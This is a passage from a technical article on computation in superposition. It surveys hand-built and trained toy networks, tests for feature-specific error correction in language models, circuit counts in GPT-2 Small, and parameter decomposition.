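This equals r when α = 1, since r is never less than −1, and 0 when α = 0, since r is never more than 1. Two of the four neurons handle the coordinates, and the other two pass α through the step function s from layer to layer. The switches caused another problem. Every circuit has the same weights for them, but the theory had assumed that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, so that their errors partly cancel. The researchers added small negative weights to balance the shared part.

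The points start at a distance of 1 from the origin. An error of 1 therefore means that the circuit does no better than always answering with the origin. By this standard, the following numbers of rotations succeeded:

| Active circuits | Rotations that work for the average circuit | Rotations that work for every circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

For one active circuit, the theory's formula predicts a typical error of about 0.17 after the fifth rotation, but in the test it had reached at least 1. The predictions were good while errors were small. The theory predicts that the mean squared error grows by a constant amount per layer, but the measured errors grew faster and faster with depth. The researchers think the noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, which let more noise through and switched on still more neurons. They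 call this a seizure.

The error seems to start in the switches of inactive circuits. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with one active circuit has a switch value of ⅙, which the step function removes. One that shares a neuron with each of two active circuits has a switch value of ⅓, which is above the step function's limit of ¼. When two circuits are active, about ten of the 555 inactive ones have this higher value.

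Extra error-correcting layers could remove errors from the switches, which should be exactly 0 or 1, but not from the points. A point can be anywhere on the circle, so there is no fixed value to round it to unless the angles are restricted to a fixed set. More copies of each neuron would reduce the overlap, but with this method of placing the copies, 557 was the largest number of circuits that could have six copies each without two circuits sharing more than one neuron per set. The researchers could also have stored the list of active circuits at the start and copied it from layer to layer, but they chose not to because in a real network the choice of circuits probably depends on earlier computations.

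A network of this size could give 250 circuits their own neurons, so the 557 circuits in the test are only a little more than twice what is possible without superposition. For one active circuit, the formula D²/(z²d²) gives 62,500, more than a hundred times as many. With the factor of log T included, the limit is still about 7,000. The formula describes how capacity grows in very wide networks and leaves out constants that matter at this size.

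One of the researchers later said that the theory works when Td²/D² is below 0.004. With 1,000 neurons and d = 4, that allows 250 circuits, which requires no superposition. But the number of circuits allowed grows with the square of the width. If this threshold holds in larger networks, 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without superposition.

These limits make it puzzling that language models remember so many facts. The researchers suspect that many of the circuits are shallow, so errors have fewer layers in which to build up, and that many facts don't need independent circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" both end in "Paris", so one set of neurons could handle every lookup with that answer. The researchers have only begun to test this idea on small models.

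## Do small trained networks compute in superposition?

People chose the weights in all the constructions so far, including the network that rotated points with 557 circuits. Since 2025 researchers have trained several small networks to find out whether training also produces computation in superposition. The answer depends on the task and on how the training loss counts errors.

### Fifty neurons for 100 functions

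Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a small network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. It receives 100 features, most of them zero on any one input and the rest between −1 and 1, and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature xᵢ. A fixed random embedding turns the features into directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and a single layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its results to it. The stream carries the xᵢ term to the output, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

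A network that doesn't share neurons can give one neuron each to 50 features and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature causes an error only when it is positive, and the squared error per active feature, averaged over all 100 features, is then 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06. It handled all 100 features about equally well, with several neurons contributing to each, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

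Braun and colleagues doubted whether their network computed in superposition. Computation in superposition should work only when inputs are sparse, and they suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than it should. They could not settle the question, so they called what the network did "compressed computation" instead.

### The unintended mixing term

The doubts were justified, though the cause was different. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual stream. Any two of the random embedding directions overlap by about 0.03, so if one feature has the value 0.8, the stream adds about 0.024 or −0.024 to the output of every other feature. Training pushes the neurons to cancel these leaks. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole setup is equivalent to training a plain layer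 of 50 neurons on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

This extra work makes the task easier. Suppose there are two features and one neuron, and only one feature is active at a time, with value 1 or −1. Without mixing, the neuron can compute the output for the first feature and ignore the second. The squared error is then 0 when the first feature is 1 and 1 when the second feature is 1, which averages to ½. The neuron can also handle both features by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sending half of the result to each output. When the first feature is 1, the outputs are then (½, ½) instead of (1, 0), so the squared error is again ½ and sharing the neuron is no improvement.

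Now suppose each feature also adds half its value to the other's target. When the first feature is 1, the targets are (1, ½), and a shared neuron that sends ¾ to each output has a squared error of ⅛. When the first feature is −1, the targets are (0, −½) and the neuron outputs 0, so the error is ¼. The average over both signs is 3/16, compared with ¼ without this mixing. The error is lower because mixing makes the two targets more alike, so one neuron can approximate both more closely.

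The same happens with 100 features. Mixing strengthens some combinations of features and weakens others. The 50 neurons can reproduce only 50 combinations, so the network does best by keeping the strongest. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons read from and wrote to the 50 strongest combinations almost exclusively. A rough calculation based on this predicts that the loss is lowest, at about 0.063, when the entries of M have a typical size of about 0.03. In the experiments, the loss fell as the entries grew from zero, was lowest near 0.03, and then rose. The original embedding happened to be close to the best size.

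Bhagat and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the mixing. A network trained on the clean target did no better than the baseline that ignores half the features. When they trained a network with mixing and then switched to the clean target, its loss went straight back to the baseline, so the mixing was not just helping training find a solution that would have worked without it. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights directly from M by factoring it into two smaller matrices, one with no negative entries. These weights beat the baseline but had a higher loss than the trained network, so part of the trained solution remains unexplained.

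### Why the loss function matters

No choice of weights could have beaten the baseline on the clean task when one feature is active at a time. The neurons have no bias, so doubling a single positive feature doubles every output. We can therefore describe the network by a 100 × 100 table of each feature's effect on each output. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because everything passes through 50 neurons, at most 50 rows of the table can be linearly independent, so its total squared error is at least 50. The baseline already achieves this minimum by computing half the features perfectly.

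Training on squared error therefore doesn't favor sharing neurons here. A commenter on the work of Bhagat and colleagues suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, since computation in superposition produces many small errors instead of a few large ones. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this with the mean fourth power of the errors. (Stefan Heimersheim also worked on both earlier papers.) In the example with two features and one neuron, the fourth-power error is ½ if the neuron handles only one feature, but only 2 × (½)⁴ = ⅛ if it handles both.

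They removed the residual stream, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and kept 50 neurons and 100 features, with two features active on average. Training with squared error again gave a network that computed half the features and ignored the rest. Training with the fourth power of the error gave one that computed all 100 about equally well. To measure how evenly the error was spread, they computed each feature's error on inputs where that feature was positive, then divided the standard deviation of these errors across features by their mean. The ratio was about 1 for squared error and about 0.03 for the fourth power. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar results to 4, so the exponent has to be above 2 but need not be 4.

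By the fourth-power measure, the baseline that ignores half the features has 28 times the loss of the trained network, but by the squared error that the original study used, the trained network is worse than this baseline. It outputs about 0.81 for a feature whose value is 1, so by the interference formula given earlier, 100 features in 50 dimensions must leak about 0.08 on average into each of the 99 other outputs. The squared errors add up to at least 0.69 per active feature, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. The trained network is still more useful if a later layer can ignore values as small as 0.08, because that layer can then use all 100 features, whereas it could not recover the 50 that the baseline ignores.

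Borobia and colleagues found the same split between the two losses in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. As with the published dictionaries, they calculated how many features can be active before linear probes must fail for some feature. Under squared error, some features were unreadable even when nothing else was active, as we would expect if the network had dropped them. Under the fourth-power loss, the limit rose from about 4.5 active features in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. They had recorded a prediction of 10.8 for the widest networks before training them. But the trained networks were only moderately better than random directions of the same shape, and their advantage shrank from a factor of 1.42 to 1.18 as width increased.

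### The solution, taken apart

In the fourth-power network, each of the 5,000 weights from features to neurons is either around 0.34 or around −0.02. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has a large positive weight. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword switch on and the others stay at zero.

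Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so another feature usually activates few of a given feature's neurons. The output weights then read each feature mainly from its own codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that these weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). The pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing the input weights. The scaling explains why the network outputs 0.81 where it should output 1. Since most features are inactive, shrinking every output a little reduces the many small errors on inactive features but adds one moderate error on the active feature.

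The researchers tested whether the output weights use the codeword to identify the active feature. They took the values that one feature produces on its codeword neurons and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature. They did this for every pair of features whose codewords have the same length, and the largest output always belonged to the second feature. So the choice of neurons determines which output is largest.

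They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for every neuron in a codeword, one for every neuron outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the original, which has 10,000 trained weights. It still needs a list of codewords, but codewords that the researchers designed themselves worked as well as the original ones, provided that every neuron served the same number of features and the overlaps between codewords were small.

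| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, every input weight fitted separately, pseudoinverse output | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two input values, freely trained output weights | 1.06 |
| Designed codewords with even sharing and small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
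| Half the features exact, half ignored | about 28 |

The remaining 13 percent has two sources. First, the large input weights aren't all equal, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two-thirds of the variation. But when the researchers fitted weights to a designed code in which every neuron serves the same number of features, the weights varied almost as much. Second, the trained output weights differ slightly from a pseudoinverse, and nobody has explained why.

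The researchers found the same codes and nearly the same three numbers when they restored the 1,000-dimensional embedding without the residual connection, so the solution did not depend on leaving out the embedding. In a larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were also even across features, but the researchers did not check the codes. The pattern resembles the random sparse connections in the universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, but the trained network handles continuous values rather than on-or-off inputs and lacks that construction's guarantee for every sparse input.

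### A dense circuit for the universal AND

Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task itself and got a different result. In the standard setup, three of 100 inputs are active, a layer of 1,000 neurons processes them, and a trained readout has to give the AND of every pair. Each neuron in the trained network reads every input with one of two weights, whereas each neuron in the theoretical construction reads only a few inputs. The weights are typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible order.

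For any two inputs x and y, this divides the neurons into four groups according to the two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons in each group output the following:

| x | y | Both weights 0.1 | Weight 0.1 on x, −0.25 on y | Weight −0.25 on x, 0.1 on y | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
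| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout works as it does for random weights. Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of x and y. Averaging over each group again reduces the noise from other active inputs. Other combinations of the columns give other functions of x and y, including "exactly one of the two", so this is a general way to read functions from a dense layer.

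The network used this dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own. Newgas offers two explanations. One is that noise shrinks faster in the dense circuit than in a sparse one as the layer gets wider. But this argument is about very wide layers. At the size Newgas trained, the same formulas give the sparse layer less noise if each of its neurons reads a tenth of the inputs. The other explanation seems stronger. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favors spreading a computation over many neurons.

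It isn't clear how much the first layer learned. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar, as in the early experiment by Hänni and colleagues. Two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. The circuit needs sparse inputs. With about ten or more of the 100 inputs active, training often found worse solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4. The task is also easier in some ways than those real networks face, because each input and each AND has its own dimension and the readout has far more weights than the layer.

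### A network that learned a Bloom filter

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) uses a task closer to what a language model does when it predicts the next word. The input is the sum of a few tokens' embeddings, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network has to output equal probabilities for those tokens and zero for the rest of a much larger vocabulary. It has one hidden layer, and its residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

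The trained weights again took two clusters of values, so that each token had its own small set of neurons. Gibson recognized this as a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores sets compactly. Suppose token A has the neurons {1, 4, 7} and token B has {2, 4, 9}. If the input contains A and B, the neurons {1, 2, 4, 7, 9} become active. The network then compares every token's set with the active neurons. A token with {2, 5, 9} has only two of its three neurons active, so it gets a low score. But a token with {2, 7, 9} has all three active, so it gets a high score even though it isn't in the input. A Bloom filter can produce false positives like this one, but it never misses a token that is in the input.

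The activation levels vary with the random multipliers and with how many tokens share a neuron, and the hidden layer has to turn them into something close to on or off. Gibson found that it does, and that each token uses exactly the same neurons for output as for input. The explanation also predicted the network's mistakes. On most inputs the probability was almost uniform over the right tokens, but on rare inputs an extra token received an equal share. In one such case, Gibson found that the extra token's neurons were all active because of the other tokens. Tokens with all but one of their neurons active received small, nearly equal probabilities.

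In such a network, overlap between the active tokens' sets helps on a given input, because fewer neurons are active and false positives are less likely. The network's outputs are almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few, whereas every output of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's ReLU network is slightly wrong. Gibson couldn't explain why the probabilities are so uniform, since a simplified account of the weights predicts worse performance than the network achieves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that much the same details are unexplained in both networks, including why the positive weights vary.

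### Memorizing names without superposition

A network may also use some other method to solve a task that seems to call for superposition. One study used a network that had to recognize eight famous athletes by first and last name, and reject mismatched pairs such as "Peyton Ruth". The researchers first built a six-neuron network by hand. Each neuron reads the first and last names of four athletes with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if the input contains both a first and a last name from its list. Every athlete is on the lists of three neurons, and the network accepts a name if the neurons' outputs add up to more than 2.5. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and is accepted, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two and is rejected. With codes like these, 12 neurons can recognize 64 athletes.

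Then they trained a six-neuron network on the same task. Some of its neurons worked like the handmade ones, but others worked in pairs in a different way. The network gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. For example, "Babe" might score 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" scores 2 and "Manning" −2. A real athlete's scores add up to 0, but those of "Peyton Ruth" add up to 1. One neuron detects positive sums, its partner detects negative ones, and both count as evidence that the name isn't a real athlete's.

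Two neurons of this kind can in principle recognize any number of athletes, as long as no name appears in two pairs. The neurons respond only to mismatches and never represent which athlete is present, so this isn't superposition. A later layer could not use their output to determine the athlete's sport. The researchers confirmed that a two-neuron network can learn this solution, though training often needed help to find it. The ratio of memorized facts to neurons therefore can't show that a network computes in superposition.

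### Codes in networks trained on logic

Adler and colleagues looked for their feature channel codes in networks trained on logical formulas. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, and had to detect whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were active. The two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights in neurons that counted in favor of a positive answer. For instance, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on the same six neurons. Neurons that counted against a positive answer mostly gave the two inputs opposite weights, so they responded when only one was active.

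The researchers recovered the formula from the network's weights, without using its activations. They took the absolute values of the input weights and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar to its own. If the network had seen enough training data to learn the task well, this identified nearly every pair correctly.

In larger tests, the formulas contained up to 64 groups of four inputs, and the network had to detect whether all the inputs in some group were active. With four groups and 64 neurons, each group had about 14 favorable neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs, compared with about two expected by chance. With more groups, the network had too few positive weights to give each group that many neurons. About half of the neurons are favorable, and each can have positive weights on only about half of the inputs, or it could not distinguish four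 inputs of one group from four inputs of different groups. With 32 neurons and 32 inputs, this allows about 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights, enough to give one neuron to each of 64 groups or two to each of 32 groups. The networks reached this limit almost exactly, and errors began to appear when the limit was near or below two neurons per group.

This is good evidence that training finds codes, but weak evidence of computation in superposition. Errors began when there were about as many groups as neurons, and Adler and colleagues write that they did not really achieve superposition in these experiments. In the network with 16 neurons and eight pairs, the codes overlapped although there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. The researchers suggest that this happens because there are many more overlapping codes than separate ones. The codes also do not fully explain how the networks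 became accurate. In a network they tracked during training, the favorable codes had formed by about the second epoch, but the error was still around 55 percent. It disappeared only when the neurons that count against an answer had developed their own pattern.

### What counts as a test

Of the four kinds of evidence these experiments used, a low loss can mislead most easily. The compressed-computation network beat its baseline because the task contained a term that its designers had not intended, and the two-neuron name network would pass any test that counted facts per neuron. Comparing losses is informative only if the baseline is the best network that doesn't share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore added a stronger baseline that gives the ignored features a constant output. This lowered the baseline's loss by only 7 percent, leaving it 26 times higher than the trained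 network's.

A pattern in the weights is better evidence if it is rarer in random networks, so Adler and colleagues compared their codes with random weights. Newgas's frozen layer shows why this comparison matters. Measures of how efficiently features are packed need the same comparison. Borobia and colleagues showed that random directions come as close to the theoretical minimum of interference as well-trained ones, so coming close to it proves nothing about what a network has learned.

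Interventions can rule out an explanation, as removing the mixing term did for the original compressed-computation result. But an intervention tests only the part of the network it changes. The codeword swap shows that the output weights identify features by their neurons, but not how well the network separates two features that are active together.

The most demanding test of an explanation is to build a network from it and compare that network with the trained one. The comparison measures what the explanation leaves out, such as the 13 percent in the fourth-power network. Bhagat and colleagues learned from a failure of this test, when the weights they built from the mixing matrix did not match the trained network's loss. A built network can still mislead if it only gives the right answers, as the handmade name network did, so it should also make the same mistakes as the trained one. The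 best evidence for the Bloom filter is that the sets of neurons predict which wrong token the network will add and when.

All the trained networks here have one hidden layer, and the researchers knew their features in advance. None has to pass its results to another layer for further computation, so no experiment has yet shown whether training produces the error-correction steps that the theory of deep networks requires.

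## Do large language models compute in superposition?

Researchers can't check which neurons serve each feature in a language model, as they did in the small trained networks, because nobody has a list of the model's true features. But the theory of deep networks predicts that a network computing in superposition has to suppress small false signals while keeping real ones, and researchers can test this without such a list.

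Such a network should be more sensitive to some changes in its activations than to others. Suppose an activation has 3,600 dimensions and the next layer ignores any readout below ¼. Adding a vector of length 1 along one feature's direction raises that feature's readout by 1, which is enough to affect the next layer. Adding a vector of the same length in a random direction typically changes each feature's readout by only about 0.017, and the next layer ignores all these changes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for this difference in six language models.

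### Activation plateaus

Their test builds on an effect first studied in GPT-2. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and they called this flat region an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such regions emerge during training and become better defined with more training and in larger models.

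Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. They moved step by step from one short text's activation to another's, such as from "The house was big" to "The house was in". For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first text's output (a plateau) and then switched abruptly to the second's. Each layer made the switch sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. This fits the theory, in which neurons do the correcting.

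But plateaus alone are weak evidence. A commenter on the 2024 work argued that they should appear in any network that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that the results still needed some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires. He also lost confidence in a second finding, that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a step toward another real activation than to a step in a random direction. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (2024) used better baselines, which suggested that the choice of comparison might explain most of the difference. For example, directions that also pointed away from the original activation changed the output more.

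### Mixing two directions

The 2026 experiment avoids that problem by using only the part of each direction that is perpendicular to the original activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took activations from an early layer, usually layer 2, for 30 short pieces of web text. They rotated each activation toward a chosen direction without changing its length, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau breaks at the angle where this distance passes a threshold.

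They then rotated the activations toward mixtures of two directions. Let u be the distance an activation has moved along the first direction, divided by the distance that breaks the plateau when it moves along that direction alone. Let v be the same quantity for the second direction. The researchers recorded where each mixture breaks the plateau and fitted the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the curve is a circle. An equal mixture breaks the plateau when u and v are both 0.71, at a distance of √(0.71² + 0.71²) ≈ 1, the same as for either direction alone. If p = 2.3, u and v must both reach 0.74, so the distance is about 5 percent longer. As p grows, the curve approaches a square and the extra distance approaches 41 percent, because in the limit the plateau breaks only when one direction reaches its own threshold.

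The researchers assume that the model's response to a change x depends on

w₁|f₁ · x|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · x|ᵖ + …

where each fᵢ is a feature direction and wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. With two perpendicular features of equal sensitivity and p = 2, a step of length 1 at any angle φ between them gives cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. The response is the same everywhere, so it gives no sign of which directions are the features. With p = 4, the sum is 1 along either feature but only ½ halfway between them. Adding more features doesn't help when p = 2. However many squares the sum contains, we can rewrite it using no more perpendicular directions than the activation space has dimensions, so it can't favor a much larger number of features over their mixtures. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

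### The exponents

The researchers tested three kinds of candidate features. The first were 33 contrastive directions, each the average difference between the activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered 14 concepts (including gender, wealth and refusal), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The second were the 33 most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The third came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and averages of differences between randomly paired activations. The last control is the strictest, because its directions are made in the same way as the contrastive ones but without a shared concept.

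For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the results were:

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an equal mixture, from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
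| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in the other five models, which come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families and have 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, the threshold, the measure of change or the source of the text.

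The researchers checked the method on a toy network that has known features and removes noise from inputs with two active features. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. They drew its weights at random and adjusted only two overall scales, without training, so the network shows what error correction looks like under this test but not whether training produces it. The true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. The contrastive directions could therefore be rough approximations of features with a higher exponent, although the toy network differs too much from a language model for the numbers to be directly comparable.

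### What the exponents can't settle

The effect is small but consistent, and the comparison with averaged random differences makes it hard to attribute to the general shape of the activations. The result shows that the models treat some meaningful directions differently from mixtures of them. It is much less clear whether superposition is the reason, and the researchers write in the online version of *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that they "cannot directly show" that superposition occurs.

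A network with no superposition can give an exponent above 2. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x − ½) and another computes ReLU(y − ½). A step along x alone starts to have an effect at length 0.5, but a step halfway between x and y has none until length 0.71. This is the extreme case of the square, even though the two features don't share a neuron or a direction. The exponent is therefore evidence for thresholds that act on particular features. Computation in superposition needs such thresholds, but other networks may also have them.

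The experiment also tested only 33 contrastive directions, while Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions at each layer. Superposition would require the model to favor more directions than would fit at right angles, and a test of so few directions can't show that.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest other explanations for the plateaus. Training may make models robust to small changes for reasons unrelated to interference. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface, and the model may push nearby points back onto it without using fixed feature directions. Some correction between layers seems to be of a different kind. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven major open-source model families, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. A layer that simply shrank whatever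 the previous one added would dampen changes in every direction equally and leave the exponent at 2. Such shrinking could contribute to plateaus but not to the difference between features and mixtures.

The prediction may be too simple. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features, where interference is an error to minimize and filter out. Features in real text are often correlated. If "French" and "Paris" tend to occur together, some overlap between their directions could help the model, so there would be less need to suppress it.

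The evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed, because their latents pass one test for features and fail another. *Finding features in transformers*, an earlier study by the same researchers, found that contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did, while autoencoder latents mostly behaved like random directions. This doesn't contradict the later exponent of about 2.2, which compares a mixture with its two components and so can exceed 2 even when neither component is unusually sensitive. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from latents lacked the plateaus that surround real activations.

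A high exponent is not enough to identify a feature either. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They had hoped to use the exponent to discover features without labeled data, but these preliminary results made them doubt it would work.

They also tried the test on the J-lens, an Anthropic technique that assigns a direction to each token and uses them to read a kind of working memory inside a model. Ferreira da Silva reported results for 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words in Qwen3.6-27B. Contrastive directions in that model passed, but the J-lens directions did not. Yet *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* had judged the J-lens useful and replicated the paper's core claims on the same model. Ferreira da Silva concluded that the result should lower confidence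 in both the J-lens and the test.

### Remembering more facts than there are neurons

A more indirect argument starts from the number of facts that language models store. GPT-2 stores many facts about people called Michael, including Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. Sparse autoencoders suggest that an activation holds only about 30 to 100 features at once, so GPT-2 can't represent all these facts whenever "Michael" appears in the input. It has to use the context to look up the one it needs. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it needs to compute something like "Michael" AND "Jordan" AND "sport". Researchers generally think that MLPs do these lookups. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If it stores more facts than that, it seems to have to compute more ANDs than it has neurons, which is the task studied in the theory.

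But facts per neuron is a poor measure, as the two-neuron network that recognized any number of athletes showed. Facts can also share a neuron when they have the same answer, which the researchers who built the network of 557 circuits suspect is common. For example, a neuron could compute

ReLU(Eiffel Tower + Louvre + Notre-Dame + asks for the city − 1)

where each input is 0 or 1. If the text mentions one of these landmarks and asks for its city, the neuron outputs 1 and can promote "Paris". It stores three facts and could store many more, as long as only one landmark comes up at a time. But it computes only one function, "a Paris landmark whose city is in question", so this is not computation in superposition. The model still needs weights to record which landmarks belong on the list, but the number of neurons it needs depends on the number of different answers more than on the number of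 facts.

Ablation could help distinguish the two cases. Removing the neuron above would damage many facts about Paris and little else. If a model computes its lookups in superposition, removing a neuron should slightly damage many unrelated facts instead.

Sharing a neuron among facts with the same answer saves no neurons when only one fact has that answer, and a model may need several neurons for one answer if the questions that lead to it have little in common. A layer might also combine sharing with superposition by giving each answer a group of neurons and letting the groups overlap. The memory argument therefore makes computation in superposition plausible, but its strength depends on how many different lookups remain after the model has merged the ones it can.

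### How many circuits does GPT-2 Small have?

The most direct way to find out is to split a model's weights into parts and count them. One of the researchers behind the 557-circuit network did this with models like GPT-2 Small, using rank-one matrices as the parts. Each one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction. In these very early results, layers rarely had more parts than neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, so this is far below the theoretical limit for superposition, which is roughly one circuit per weight, or millions. The researcher guessed that much wider models have more circuits relative to their neurons, but doubted that any real model comes close to the limit.

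If this holds up, it is good news for interpretability, because there would be fewer circuits to understand. It is also evidence against extensive computation in superposition, at least in small models. It doesn't rule out superposition of features, since 2,000 parts in a layer would be fewer than the layer's neurons but far more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

The count also needs careful interpretation. Any weight matrix that feeds a layer of neurons splits exactly into one rank-one part per neuron, given by that neuron's input weights, so a method that failed to separate circuits sharing the same neurons could produce a similar count.

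We also shouldn't expect a model of this size to reach the limit. By the rule of thumb from the rotation experiment, a layer with 3,072 neurons has room for about 2,400 independent circuits of four neurons each, compared with 768 if every circuit had its own neurons. A model that used superposition as fully as that construction allows would have only about three times as many circuits as it could fit without sharing neurons. An early method could miss a threefold difference, though a thousandfold one would be hard to miss.

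Newer decompositions cover larger parts of a model's computation. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters* reports that a recent decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model needs only a small fraction of its parts to account for the model's behavior on any one input. Computation in superposition requires this kind of sparsity, but a model would also show it if every circuit had its own neurons and was rarely needed.

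## Can a network's computations be read from its weights?

The count of rank-one parts in GPT-2 Small comes from parameter decomposition, the main practical alternative to listing features. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts, and looks for a split in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input. A network's architecture and weights determine what it computes, but its activations at a layer do not, because networks that compute different things can have identical activations there. A full account of the weights must also include a rule like "but not".

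### What the right answer looks like

A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ. It maps an activation x to (v · x)u, so it reads from direction v and writes to direction u. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, but most of these sums don't explain what the network computes.

The earlier network with three features in a plane shows which way of splitting a weight matrix into a sum of parts we want. It stores the features by multiplying their values by a matrix with the rows (1, −½, −½) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2). If we split this matrix by rows, we get two parts that each read a mixture of features, and storing feature 2 or feature 3 takes both. If we split it by columns, we get three parts that each read one feature and write that feature's direction. When only one feature is active, the network needs only that feature's part, because the other two multiply zero.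 We prefer the column split because each part stores a single feature and, although there are more parts in total, the network needs fewer per input on average.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested whether training could find the column split in a network that stores five features in two dimensions. Of the 20 parts they allowed, five came to match the columns, almost perfectly in direction and to within about 1 percent in length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The result was the same for 40 features in 10 dimensions.

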